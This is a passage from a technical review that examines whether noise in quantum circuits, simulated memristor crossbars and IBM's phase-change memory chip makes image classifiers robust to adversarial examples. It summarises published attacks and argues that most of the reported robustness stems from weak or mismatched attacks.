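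However, the noise does not make this classifier more robust. Du, Hsieh and colleagues also prove that depolarising noise never changes which label has the highest score. With enough measurements, the noisy circuit therefore labels every input as the noiseless one does, so both have the same adversarial examples. Noise improves only the certificate, because the certificate's formula is very loose when there is little noise.

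A simpler argument gives a larger certificate without noise. By definition, a change of τ in trace distance cannot change the probability of any measurement outcome by more than τ. The noiseless circuit therefore keeps its label for the iris under any change smaller than 0.589 − 0.5 = 0.089. The formula with noise certifies only 0.047 for q = 0.5 and 0.010 for q = 0.1, and with two labels it never certifies more than the noiseless argument. The noise also brings the scores closer together, so the classifier needs more measurements to find the right label.

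This agrees with the simulations in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise* (Winderl, Franco and Lorenz, 2023), which retested the idea on several datasets, including handwritten digits. In these simulations, depolarising noise did not make classifiers with more than two labels more robust.

Other quantum certificates rely on noise that the defender adds. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (2020) applies depolarising noise to the input, as the quantum counterpart of randomised smoothing. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise* (2022) uses random rotations, in what Winderl and colleagues describe as a theoretical study. Du, Hsieh and colleagues intended to use the noise a device already has, but they assumed it was all depolarising and did not test a real device. Real quantum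 hardware also has other kinds of error, so its owner would face the same measurement problem as the owner of an analog chip.

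## Simulated memristor crossbars

Without a certificate, the claim that an analog chip's errors protect its network depends on failed attacks. Much of the early evidence comes from simulations of memristor crossbars. A memristor is a device with an adjustable resistance that persists without power, so it can store one weight of a neural network. A crossbar is a grid of memristors that multiplies inputs by the stored weights. The multiplication is inexact, which makes networks less accurate, but in 2020 two groups reported that the same errors made them harder to attack.

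### Multiplying with currents

In a crossbar, a memristor sits at every point where a horizontal wire crosses a vertical one. Each input number becomes a voltage on a horizontal wire, and each memristor stores a weight as its conductance, the inverse of its resistance. By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor is the voltage times the conductance. The currents in a column flow into the same vertical wire, where they add up, so column j delivers

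$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}.$$

Suppose the two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the memristors in one column have conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens. The column's current is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 microamperes. All columns work at once, so a single step multiplies the inputs by the whole matrix of weights. The weights stay in the memory, which saves much of the energy that digital chips spend on moving data. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents into digital numbers.

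One crossbar is too small to hold a layer of a real network, so the simulator in *GENIEx* (Chakraborty, Ali and colleagues, 2020) divides the weight matrix into crossbar-sized tiles. A memristor can hold only a limited number of levels, so the simulator also splits each 16-bit weight into four pieces and stores them in separate devices. The inputs arrive four bits at a time, and digital circuits combine the partial results.

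### Where the errors come from

A crossbar's wires, and the circuits that supply its voltages and read its currents, all have some resistance. A column of 64 memristors, each with a resistance of 100,000 ohms and the same voltage, has a combined resistance of about 1,560 ohms. Another 100 ohms at the end of the column makes the total current 6% too low. With 32 memristors the shortfall is 3%, and with 64 memristors of 300,000 ohms it is 2%. Larger crossbars and less resistive memristors therefore make larger errors, and larger crossbars also have longer wires, which add resistance.

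If these were the only errors, the crossbar would still compute a weighted sum of its inputs, but with slightly wrong weights. The memristors also add an error that depends on the inputs. In the device model that Chakraborty and colleagues used, the current through a memristor is proportional to $\sinh(V/V_0)$, with $V_0 = 0.25$ volts, so doubling the voltage from 0.25 to 0.5 volts multiplies the current by 3.1 instead of 2.

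The non-ideality factor summarises how far the currents are from their ideal values:

$$\text{NF} = \text{average of } \frac{I_{\text{ideal}} - I_{\text{actual}}}{I_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

A factor of 0.26 means that the currents are 26% too low on average. A network may tolerate this better than one might expect, because a uniform shortfall scales all of a layer's outputs alike and barely changes their ranking. The variation around the average probably does more harm.

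Chakraborty and colleagues ran detailed circuit simulations for many combinations of voltages and conductances, then trained a small neural network, GENIEx, to predict the ratio of ideal to actual current in each column. GENIEx makes no random draw, so the same voltages and conductances always give the same currents, and an image classifier simulated with it always gives the same answer for the same image. The simulated crossbar's errors vary with the input but not between runs, unlike the noise that *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* measures in real chips. Expectation over transformation doesn't help an attacker against such a crossbar, because it would only average identical gradients. Any protection has to come from the mismatch between the crossbar and the hardware on which the attacker prepares the image.

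### Attacking with and without the crossbar

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, used GENIEx to simulate three crossbars. They ran ordinary image classifiers on the simulated crossbars, without adversarial training or any other defence, and attacked the classifiers with 30 steps of PGD.

The first attacker knows all the network's weights but assumes exact digital arithmetic. The second uses a hardware-in-the-loop attack, which runs candidate images on the chip, or on a model of it, while building them. Roy and colleagues gave the second attacker the crossbar with the largest errors, a 64×64 array of 100 kΩ memristors. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each attack's images run on different hardware.

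| Hardware that runs the network | NF | No attack | 1/255, exact hardware | 1/255, 64 × 64, 100 kΩ | 2/255, exact hardware | 2/255, 64 × 64, 100 kΩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact digital | 0 | 92.44% | 19.64% | n/a | 0.51% | n/a |
| Crossbar, 64 × 64, 300 kΩ | 0.07 | 90.35% | 17.56% | 43.45% | 0.45% | 6.98% |
| Crossbar, 32 × 32, 100 kΩ | 0.14 | 90.42% | 46.12% | 31.78% | 8.51% | 2.13% |
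| Crossbar, 64 × 64, 100 kΩ | 0.26 | 88.34% | 54.98% | 28.84% | 17.22% | 1.87% |

Against an attacker who ignores the hardware, the last crossbar raises accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 19.64% to 54.98%, a gain of 35 points. The gain falls to 9 points when the attacker has the same crossbar. At 2/255, the gain is nearly 17 points against the first attacker and 1.4 against the second. Both budgets are small compared with the usual 8/255.

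The results on harder datasets were similar. On ImageNet at 1/255, accuracy under attack was 0.40% on digital hardware, 10.30% on the last crossbar when the attacker ignored it, and 0.80% when the attacker used it. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-100 were 5.78%, 28.47% and 9.73%. The crossbar lowered clean accuracy by 7 points on ImageNet and by 16 on CIFAR-100, from 71.42% to 55.48%.

Roy and colleagues take the remaining gains as evidence that the errors help even against an attacker with full knowledge. But their attack had only approximate gradients. It ran the image forward through the simulated crossbar, then computed the derivatives as if every multiplication had been exact, because chips built for inference do not support a backward pass. This amounts to BPDA with exact multiplication as the stand-in for the crossbar, so the 28.84% is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Roy and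 colleagues did not try a backward pass through GENIEx, which is a small neural network and so has a gradient. An attacker who used that gradient would need a stand-in only for the rounding steps.

They also tested other defences against the attacker who ignores the defence. Rounding each input pixel to one of 16 levels left 55.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, about the same as the last crossbar. Random activation pruning did better than any crossbar, with 64.26% at 1/255 and 44.85% at 2/255, but BPDA later broke it, so a good result in this test is weak evidence of robustness.

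### Learning the errors from the outputs

The manufacturer may keep the details of a crossbar secret, and outsiders would find it hard to measure the crossbar's internal currents. Roy and colleagues see this as an obstacle for attackers, but they also tested an attacker who needs only the network's output scores. This attacker sends the network many images, trains three substitute networks to imitate its scores, and builds adversarial examples that fool the substitutes.

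At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack left 18.91% accuracy on digital hardware, and the same images left 30.35% on the crossbar with the largest errors. When the attacker instead trained the substitutes on the crossbar's outputs, accuracy fell to 1.27%. The attacker didn't need to know the resistances or the circuit design, so keeping them secret gave no protection here. The crossbar's errors therefore fail the rule that a defender may rely only on secrets that an attacker cannot extract by querying.

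The drop from 30.35% to 1.27% probably overstates how much the attacker gained from knowing the hardware, and it does not show that the crossbar made the network more vulnerable. The images made with the crossbar's outputs also reduced accuracy to 1.95% on the crossbar with an NF of 0.07, whose accuracy under the PGD attacks that ignored the hardware was close to the digital network's. These images would therefore probably fool the digital network too, which would mean that the second set of substitutes was better for preparing attacks whatever the hardware. The hardware seems to have mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the crossbar with an NF of 0.07 kept 8.54% accuracy.

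The crossbars did best against Square Attack, the random search that uses only output scores. At 4/255, images prepared on digital hardware reduced accuracy to 9.29% on that hardware, but only to 71.18% on the crossbar with the largest errors and 73.79% on the 32 × 32 crossbar. Roy and colleagues conclude that the crossbars do more than disrupt gradients, since this attack uses none. A simpler explanation is that Square Attack stops as soon as the digital network misclassifies an image. Like the Carlini–Wagner images that failed against random resizing, its images then lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a slight shift restores the right answer.

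When the attacker could query the 32 × 32 crossbar directly, it was no harder to attack than the digital network. At 8/255, accuracy was 66.60% on the crossbar and 67.50% on digital hardware. Both figures are high because the slow simulation limited the attacker to 30 queries per image, far fewer than Square Attack usually needs. The test allows a comparison between the two kinds of hardware but doesn't show how far accuracy on either would fall under a full attack.

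### The wrong crossbar

An attacker may know that the target is a crossbar but only have access to a different one. The table of PGD results shows that attacks made on a different crossbar can be weaker than attacks that ignore the hardware. At 1/255, the crossbar with an NF of 0.07 kept 43.45% accuracy against images made on the crossbar with an NF of 0.26, but only 17.56% against images made for digital hardware. (The paper's text gives 0.60%, its ImageNet figure, instead of 17.56%.) For the 32 × 32 crossbar, images made on a different crossbar were more effective, lowering accuracy to 31.78%, compared with 46.12% for images made for digital hardware.

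In both cases the more successful attack came from the hardware whose NF was closer to the target's. When the target's NF was 0.07, digital hardware, with an NF of 0, was closer than the wrong crossbar, with an NF of 0.26. When the target was the 32 × 32 crossbar, with an NF of 0.14, the wrong crossbar was slightly closer than digital hardware. Roy and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their substitute networks, where attacks worked better when the two NFs were more alike.

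This is weak protection if the attacker can try more than one image. An attacker who submits both the image made for digital hardware and the one made on the wrong crossbar succeeds if either works, so the 43.45% would fall to 17.56% or less. The attacker could also apply expectation over transformation to the unknown hardware, averaging the loss over models of several plausible crossbars as the makers of the adversarial turtle averaged over lighting they couldn't predict. Roy and colleagues tested neither approach.

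### When lower accuracy looks like robustness

In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) simulated crossbars with resistance in the wires and surrounding circuits, and varied each memristor's conductance by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10%. They then ran an ordinary software network with the resulting conductances. They do not mention redrawing the variation for each image, so the simulated crossbar seems to be a fixed network with slightly altered weights.

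The table reports the robustness of a CIFAR-10 network under PGD as "adversarial loss", the clean accuracy minus the accuracy under attack, in percentage points. A smaller loss is supposed to mean a more robust network.

| Hardware, and source of the attack images | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, attacked directly | 83.66 | 83.75 | 83.97 | 86.88 |
| 16 × 16 crossbar, software images | 74.79 | 74.91 | 75.29 | 78.41 |
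| 16 × 16 crossbar, its own gradient | 71.78 | 71.89 | 71.97 | 73.92 |
| 64 × 64 crossbar, software images | 70.28 | 70.29 | 70.58 | 72.40 |
| 64 × 64 crossbar, its own gradient | 67.92 | 67.14 | 67.38 | 71.06 |

Adversarial loss can be lower simply because a network is less accurate on clean images, even if it is no more robust. A network that falls from 90% to 2% under attack has a loss of 88 points, while one that falls from 75% to 2% has a loss of 73. Bhattacharjee and Panda found that larger crossbars had both lower clean accuracy and lower adversarial loss, but the drop in clean accuracy alone would reduce the loss. The losses hardly change between perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 32/255, probably because there was little accuracy left to lose.

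The attack on the crossbar also seems to have been weak. It used the crossbar's own gradient, yet it lowered accuracy less than images made for the software network did. On the 64 × 64 crossbar, doubling the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 made the attack slightly less effective, although every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. In the table, images made for the software network lowered the 16 × 16 crossbar's accuracy by 78.41 points at 32/255, so its clean accuracy must have been at least 78.41%. The attack with the crossbar's own gradient lowered it by only 73.92 points, so the crossbar still classified at least 4.49% of all images correctly. A competent attack with exact gradients and such a large budget should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

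Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the result to gradient obfuscation. They write the crossbar's output as the ideal output minus an error γ, and point out that this error changes the gradient of the loss and therefore the perturbation. This can explain why adversarial images made for the software network work less well on the crossbar, but not why an attack that uses the crossbar's own gradient does badly, because the changed gradient is the right one for the network under attack.

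Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) repeated the crossbar results in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* and concluded that running a network on such hardware "guarantees better adversarial robustness". They again attributed this mainly to interference with the attacker's gradients. By their explanation, the hardware makes adversarial examples harder to find using gradients, but does not necessarily reduce their number.

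### Adversarially trained networks on crossbars

A designer who needs robustness would start with adversarial training, so the practical question is whether a crossbar adds any robustness beyond that. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with attackers who assumed exact digital hardware. The table shows the results for a small CIFAR-10 network under 50 steps of PGD. The crossbar is again the 64 × 64 one with an NF of 0.26.

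| Budget used in training | Hardware | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
| 2/255 | Crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| 6/255 | Digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |
| 6/255 | Crossbar | 69.27% | 62.88% | 42.20% |

The crossbar helped only when the attack's budget was larger than the one used in training. At smaller budgets, its errors caused more misclassifications than they prevented. Even a larger attack budget did not always help: a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 and attacked at 8/255 did slightly worse on the crossbar (18.21%) than on digital hardware (20.12%).

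In the second and third rows, the network trained at 2/255 and run on the crossbar has about the same clean accuracy as the network trained at 6/255 and run on digital hardware, but the digital network is ten points more accurate under attack at 8/255. A designer willing to give up that much clean accuracy would get more robustness by training with a larger perturbation budget than by using the crossbar, even against attackers who don't account for it.

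Adversarially trained networks also lose more clean accuracy on a crossbar. On the 64 × 64 crossbar, they lost 10.3 points on average and 20 at most, compared with an average of 6.4 for ordinary networks. Tao and colleagues compared each layer's outputs on the crossbar with the exact ones and found that the later layers of the adversarially trained networks had larger errors relative to the signal. They suggest that adversarial training tends to find sharp minima of the loss function, where a small change to the weights does more harm.

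They also tested whether ordinary noise would protect a network as well as the crossbar did. They ran the networks on digital hardware and added Gaussian noise to each layer's output, with the same mean and standard deviation as the crossbar's errors. For the network trained at 2/255, the noise that matched the 64 × 64 crossbar raised accuracy under attack by at most 4.85 points, while the crossbar raised it by up to 11.59, possibly because independent noise in thousands of outputs partly cancels in later layers, while the crossbar's errors are correlated and accumulate. An attacker who knows about the noise could average over it, and one who knows about the crossbar could run the attack on a model of it, but Tao and colleagues tested neither attack.

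### Noise measured on chips

Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, simulated random errors using data from prototype chips with resistive memory (RRAM, a kind of memristor). They made 128,000 measurements in which a column added up 64 products of random inputs and stored weights, and tabulated the probability of each of the chip's eight output levels for each true sum. For every such sum in a simulated network, they drew the output at random according to these probabilities.

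Part of this randomness may come from the simulation method. Each memristor has its own fixed error, and inputs with the same true sum can use the memristors differently, so the errors in their sums can differ. The chip would repeat the same error whenever an input was repeated, but the simulation draws a new one each time. The simulated network therefore probably gives less consistent answers than the chip would.

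Cherupally and colleagues trained networks with this noise and reported up to 6% better robustness against adversarial images made on a substitute network. They avoided attacks that use the target's own gradients because rounding to eight levels hides the gradient and gives a false sense of robustness. An attacker with the table of probabilities could use BPDA to handle the rounding and average over draws from the table to handle the noise.

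*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) also reports that training with simulated hardware errors improves robustness, even when the errors at test time are only partly known in advance. If this benefit comes from the trained weights, it should remain when the attacker has an exact model of the hardware. Most of the networks that Rakin and colleagues trained with noisy weights lost the benefit once the noise was switched off.

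### Attacks that use a chip's defects

The mismatch between a chip and its ideal version can also help an attacker. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates memristors that get stuck or drift from their programmed values, and presents VADER, a four-step attack that exploits these deviations. VADER assumes the attacker has the network's weights and can test the chip to find which memristors deviate and by how much.

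1. Make an ordinary adversarial example with PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss twice, once for the network as it runs on the chip and once for the ideal network, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Select the pixel where this difference is largest, and change the selected pixels in small steps that follow the sign of the difference.
4. If the chip still gives the right answer, go back to step 2 and add another pixel, up to a total of ten.

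Let $L'$ be the loss on the chip and L the loss of the ideal network. The difference used in steps 2 and 3 is

$$g_d = \nabla_x L' - \nabla_x L = \nabla_x (L' - L).$$

The attack increases the chip's loss relative to the ideal network's, so it searches for images that the chip gets wrong and the ideal network gets right. Lv and colleagues found that VADER's images produced activations in the ideal network much like those for clean images. A tester who checked such an image in software could therefore miss the problem.

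VADER succeeded on nearly 100% of images against adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which had resisted ordinary PGD. A version that used the ideal network's gradient in place of the difference did only slightly better than PGD, so most of VADER's advantage came from the information about the chip. The published algorithm sets no limit on how far each of the ten pixels may change, so the success rate isn't comparable with results at a fixed budget such as 8/255. Lv and colleagues also did not report the obvious comparison with an attack that follows the chip's own gradient, $\nabla_x L'$, the direction that raises the chip's loss fastest.

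Lv and colleagues also measured the effect of the deviations under ordinary attacks, and found the opposite of what Roy and colleagues had. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on adversarial examples was 49.68% on a graphics processor but only 30.90% on the simulated chip. Some of this drop may come from the training method, which compensates for the deviations. Clean accuracy was higher on the chip (91.13%) than on the graphics processor (85.11%), and a gain in clean accuracy with a loss of robustness may simply be the result of weaker adversarial training.

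Lv and colleagues suggest adversarial training that includes the chip's own deviations as a defence, and report that it resists VADER. Every chip has different deviations, so a manufacturer would presumably have to repeat this training for each one.

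## IBM's phase-change memory chip

Simulating a crossbar requires assumptions about its errors, so simulations alone can't show how a real chip responds to an attack. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2025, reports attacks on a physical chip. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues at IBM Research say they were the first to do this. Attacks succeeded less often on the chip than on digital hardware, even when the attacker could use the chip to prepare them. But the November 2024 preprint describes no attack that averaged the gradient over repeated runs, and the results do not show that the chip made adversarial examples rarer.

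### Sources of error on the chip

The chip stores its weights in phase-change memory, a type of memristor. Each device contains a material that conducts well when it is crystalline and poorly when it is amorphous, and pulses of current set how much of it is amorphous. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the chip's 64 crossbars of 256 × 256 cells, which together hold about 4.2 million weights. Each cell has four devices, two for positive weights and two for negative ones, because conductance can't be negative.

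When a crossbar multiplies inputs $x_j$ by weights $w_{ij}$, output i is roughly

$$\tilde{y}_i = \sum_j \left(w_{ij} + e_{ij} + r_{ij}\right)x_j + n_i .$$

The programming error e arises when the chip stores a weight. In Le Gallo and colleagues' procedure, the chip sends a pulse to a device, reads its conductance and adjusts the next pulse. It stops when the reading is within 5 units of the target, on a scale up to 160, or after 30 attempts. The remaining error stays constant.

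The read noise r is a fluctuation in the conductance itself. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) puts its average at about 2% of the stored conductance in IBM's model of phase-change devices. The output noise n comes mainly from the amplifiers and converters at the edge of the crossbar.

Output noise is the same size for every input, but errors in the weights matter more when the inputs are large. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) lists typical settings for IBM's simulation software. The standard deviation is 0.01 for the read noise in each weight and 0.04 for the output noise, where the largest weight and input are 1. With 256 inputs of 0.5, the read noise contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × √256 = 0.08, twice as much as the output noise. With 256 inputs of 0.1, it contributes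 0.016.

The software also models fast and slow read noise separately. It redraws the fast noise for every multiplication, while the slow noise hardly changes as the chip processes a batch of images. An attacker who averages runs made in quick succession therefore removes only the fast noise. The slow noise acts like a programming error until it changes.

The stored conductances also drift downwards with time t after programming, according to

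$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(t/t_0\right)^{-\nu}.$$

If ν is 0.05, a conductance measured one second after programming falls to 57% of that value after a day and 51% after a week. The chip can rescale its outputs to correct the average fall, but ν differs between devices. Two conductances that start equal, with ν of 0.04 and 0.06, differ by 25% after a day, and no single rescaling can correct both.

To find out which errors dominate, Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random inputs through every crossbar and calculated the weights that best explained the outputs. This separates errors in the weights from other errors, such as read noise, voltage lost in the wires and uneven converters. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.81% accuracy on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software. A simulation that included only the weight errors and the rounding to 8 bits nearly matched the chip. Both stay the same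 from run to run, so fixed errors seem to have caused most of the lost accuracy.

Lammie and colleagues used a newer programming method, which adjusts all the weights in a crossbar together to reduce the error in its outputs. *Gradient descent-based programming of analog in-memory computing cores* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this method on two earlier chips. With two devices per weight, the weight errors almost vanished after 500 rounds. The remaining error came mostly from wires and converters, and much of it probably repeats when the input repeats.

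### Training a network for an inexact chip

Networks for analog chips usually go through hardware-aware training, which adds simulated hardware errors so that the network learns to tolerate them. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues used it to move networks onto phase-change devices with no appreciable loss of accuracy (*Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, 2020). Rasch, Mackin and colleagues studied it across many kinds of network, including transformers (*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, 2023).

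Lammie and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then retrained it while multiplying its weights by random factors with a standard deviation of 0.08. In software, without any noise, the retrained network was somewhat harder to attack than the original. The attacker had exact gradients, so this gain must come from the weights and is separate from any protection the chip adds.

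The gain that Joksas and colleagues found in simulations is harder to interpret. They trained a network with 32 hidden units to recognise clothing, with 10% or 20% of its memristors stuck at their lowest conductance. A different random set was stuck at each training step. On faulty hardware, this network was more accurate during a single-step attack than a network trained without faults. But it was also more accurate before the attack, and the attacker always assumed perfect hardware. Much of its lead under attack may therefore just be better tolerance of faults.

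### Five platforms and three attacks

Lammie and colleagues compared the chip with four alternatives. Their digital platform stored weights in 4 bits and activations in 8 bits. The chip model was a simulation in which they fitted programming error, read noise and output noise to measurements. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the platform on which they prepared the attack images for the main comparison.

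| Platform | Accuracy, no attack | Attack images made on |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original network | 88.42% | The same platform |
| Software, after hardware-aware training | 87.80% | The same platform |
| Digital hardware | 86.56% | The same platform |
| Chip model | 84.85% | The same platform |
| Chip | 84.31% | The chip model |

The researchers used PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which searches for a few pixels to change and needs only the network's scores. For each attack, they varied the number of steps and the size of the perturbation, up to the point where a person might see a different object. They repeated each evaluation ten times on random hardware. To cancel the effect of drift, they alternated the altered images with the originals.

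The preprint plots the success rates on each platform as curves along which both settings increase together, but does not tabulate them. All three attacks succeeded most often on the original network, then on the retrained network, then on digital hardware, and least often on the chip. The success rates it does tabulate are for a software network with 88.39% accuracy on clean images. PGD with two steps and a budget setting of 2 fooled this network on 85.34% of images, and OnePixel with four steps and three pixels fooled it on 64.81%.

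The chip's lower clean accuracy explains little of its advantage. Attack success rates leave out the images a platform already gets wrong, which can make a less accurate platform look more robust than it is. But if 20% of correct answers survive an attack on digital hardware, 20.5% have to survive on the chip for the two to have about the same robust accuracy. The test also counts the chip's random errors as successful attacks, which raises its attack success rate.

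The source of the images makes more difference. Attacks on the digital platform are prepared and tested on the same network, whereas the images for the chip came from a model that didn't include the chip's particular programming errors. The model also treats voltage loss and other small circuit effects as random output noise. On the real chip those effects repeat, so an attacker with access to it can adapt to them.

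The digital platform appeared more robust than the retrained software network whose weights it had rounded, even though it contains nothing random. Rounding hides gradients and can stall a search that relies on small changes in the scores, so weaker attacks may explain part of this difference, and part of the chip's apparent robustness too.

The average success rate over ten evaluations also does not show how vulnerable the chip is to repeated attempts, because the same images may or may not fool it every time. Error counts for each image would settle this, but the preprint reports only the mean and standard deviation of the overall rate.

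### Building the attack on the chip

In a separate experiment, Lammie and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the chip. Their hardware-in-the-loop version of PGD worked as follows.

1. Send 2,000 random inputs through every crossbar and calculate the weights that best explain the outputs.
2. Run the current attack image on the chip, recording the input to every layer and the final scores.
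3. Put the estimated weights and the recorded values into a digital copy of the network, and compute the gradient there as if the arithmetic were exact.
4. Change the image, and return to step 2.

The calculation in step 1 finds the matrix that minimises the error over all B inputs:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\|G x_b - \tilde{y}_b\right\|_2 .$$

The researchers also ran OnePixel using the scores the chip returned. They used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, because both attacks are slow. Each new image depends on the chip's output for the previous one. If the weights drift during a long attack, the attacker can estimate them again.

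Attack images made on the chip fooled it more often than images made on the chip model did, so access to the particular device helped the attacker, as it had in Roy and colleagues' crossbar simulations. But these attacks still succeeded less often than attacks made and tested on digital hardware. Lammie and colleagues take this as evidence that the chip is robust even against an attacker with full access.

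This attack resembles BPDA, with the digital copy as the stand-in. The copy's weights should be accurate, because each output depends on at most 256 weights, so 2,000 multiplications give nearly eight measurements per weight. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the outputs have independent noise with standard deviation s, the usual least-squares formula gives an error of about s/42 in each estimated weight.

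The recorded layer inputs and scores lack this protection from noise. They come from one run of the chip and determine which units are active and how strongly the loss responds to each score. To apply expectation over transformation, the attacker would repeat step 2 several times for the same image and average the gradients from step 3. The preprint doesn't describe doing this. OnePixel has the same weakness, because it evaluates its candidates using noisy scores that the attacker could have averaged.

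Averaging over several runs at each step may make little difference. The chip's noise is mild enough to leave most clean images correctly classified, and Gao and colleagues found that many small PGD steps can average out mild noise without it. But that depends on the number and size of the steps, and Lammie and colleagues varied the number of steps and the budget but left the other attack settings at their software library's defaults. The comparison with digital hardware would be more convincing if the attack's success rate on the chip had stopped rising with both more steps and more runs per step.

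### Fixed error and fresh noise

To find out which errors matter, Lammie and colleagues switched on one source of error at a time in the chip model. They added the noise to either the weights or the outputs, and either drew it once and kept it fixed or redrew it during use. They adjusted its size until clean accuracy fell by a chosen amount. The table gives the resulting standard deviations.

| Noise | 1-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | 20-point drop |
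|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.166 | 0.252 |
| Weights, fresh | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.240 |
| Outputs, fixed | 0.279 | 0.389 | 0.470 | 0.631 |
| Outputs, fresh | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.493 | 0.665 |

On a single try, fixed and fresh errors of about the same size reduce accuracy by the same amount on average, as with the software defences that Lucas and colleagues compared. Fixed errors only make accuracy vary more from chip to chip, as Lammie and colleagues also found.

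They then used PGD to attack the four versions with the 5-point drop. The attack succeeded about as often with fixed errors as with fresh ones, and they conclude that it hardly matters whether an error recurs.

The preprint describes ten repetitions but does not say whether the attack images were tested with the same fixed error that was present when the attacker prepared them. The answer affects what can be concluded about the cause. If each repetition drew a new error, the fixed error was as unpredictable to the attacker as fresh noise. An image would then have the same probability of fooling the classifier in both cases, so similar success rates would be unsurprising.

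If the attacker did have the same fixed error, the target was an ordinary deterministic network whose slightly altered weights the attacker knew. Fresh noise gave no more protection than the fixed error did, so the chip's unpredictability would not be the cause of its apparent robustness.

In either case, the finding applies to a single try, since resubmitting the same image helps the attacker only against fresh noise.

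For the same loss of accuracy, noise in the outputs reduced the attack success rate more than noise in the weights did. When Lammie and colleagues mixed the two, the attack succeeded more often as the share of weight noise rose. They suggest that output noise protects more because its size does not depend on the input, and conclude that this property matters while the noise's location hardly does. Their experiment can't separate location from input dependence, because all of the weight noise and none of the output noise had an effect that depended on the input.

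### What could have lowered the success rate

At least three mechanisms could make the chip look more robust. The errors may have moved the boundaries between classes so that fewer adversarial examples exist within the budget. They may instead give each draw different adversarial examples, so that few perturbations work on most draws. Or the attack may have failed to find perturbations that do work on most draws, because its gradients or scores were too noisy.

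Two tests on the chip model would distinguish these explanations. The first fixes every random value and uses the same values to prepare and test the attack. The second prepares the attack on the average over many random draws and tests it on new draws. Both attacks must run for enough steps that the success rate levels off. The table shows the success rate each explanation predicts, where "high" means about as high as for the retrained network in software.

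| Explanation | Same fixed draw throughout | Average over many draws, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Moved boundaries | Low | Low |
| Mismatch between draws | High | Low |
| Attack too weak | High | High |

The first test can also be adapted to the real chip by running the network in exact arithmetic with the weights estimated from the 2,000 multiplications. This copy would keep the chip's fixed weight errors but remove the noise. If it is as easy to attack as the retrained network, the fixed errors have not made adversarial examples much rarer.

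Moved decision boundaries seem the least likely explanation. There is no obvious reason why small random errors in the weights would remove adversarial examples from a network that never had adversarial training. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, most of the crossbar's advantage disappeared once the attacker used the same crossbar. Attacks on IBM's chip also worked better when they were run through the real chip, which suggests that mismatch played some part there too. Without the averaged test, it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from weak attacks.

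### Less noise, less protection

The apparent protection depends on how much the noise degrades the model. With fresh noise in the weights alone, the chip model needed a standard deviation of at least 0.125 to match the chip's robustness, which lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Noise that lowered it by 1 or 2.5 points gave much less protection than the chip.

Manufacturers are trying to reduce that damage. The CIFAR-10 network that Le Gallo and colleagues ran on the same type of chip lost less than one point of accuracy, whereas Lammie and colleagues' network lost 4.11. The networks differ, so the two figures do not measure progress, but the smaller loss shows that the chip can run a classifier with little damage to accuracy. Lammie and colleagues expect the chip's robustness to decline as the technology improves, and suggest that designers could deliberately keep or add output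 noise. Such a design would closely resemble the software defences that add noise to activations, and would need testing with averaged gradients for the same reasons.

Drift has the opposite effect, since it makes the chip less accurate with age. In simulations based on measured drift rates, clean accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. Attack success rates also tended to fall, mostly during the first day. But the older chip starts with fewer correct answers, so a larger share of them must survive the attack to keep robust accuracy the same. If 40% survive on the new chip, about 43% must survive after a week.

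### Protection in practice

Lammie and colleagues make a reasonable case that the chip is harder to attack in practice than a digital processor. Their strongest attack requires the inputs and outputs of every crossbar, which an outsider would have to get by probing voltages or through a side-channel attack (inferring hidden values from physical signals). Someone who rents a classifier over the internet can't do this, though the owner of a device containing the chip might be able to. The protection also requires nothing extra if a company already wants the chip for its energy efficiency, since the noise and the hardware-aware training come with it.

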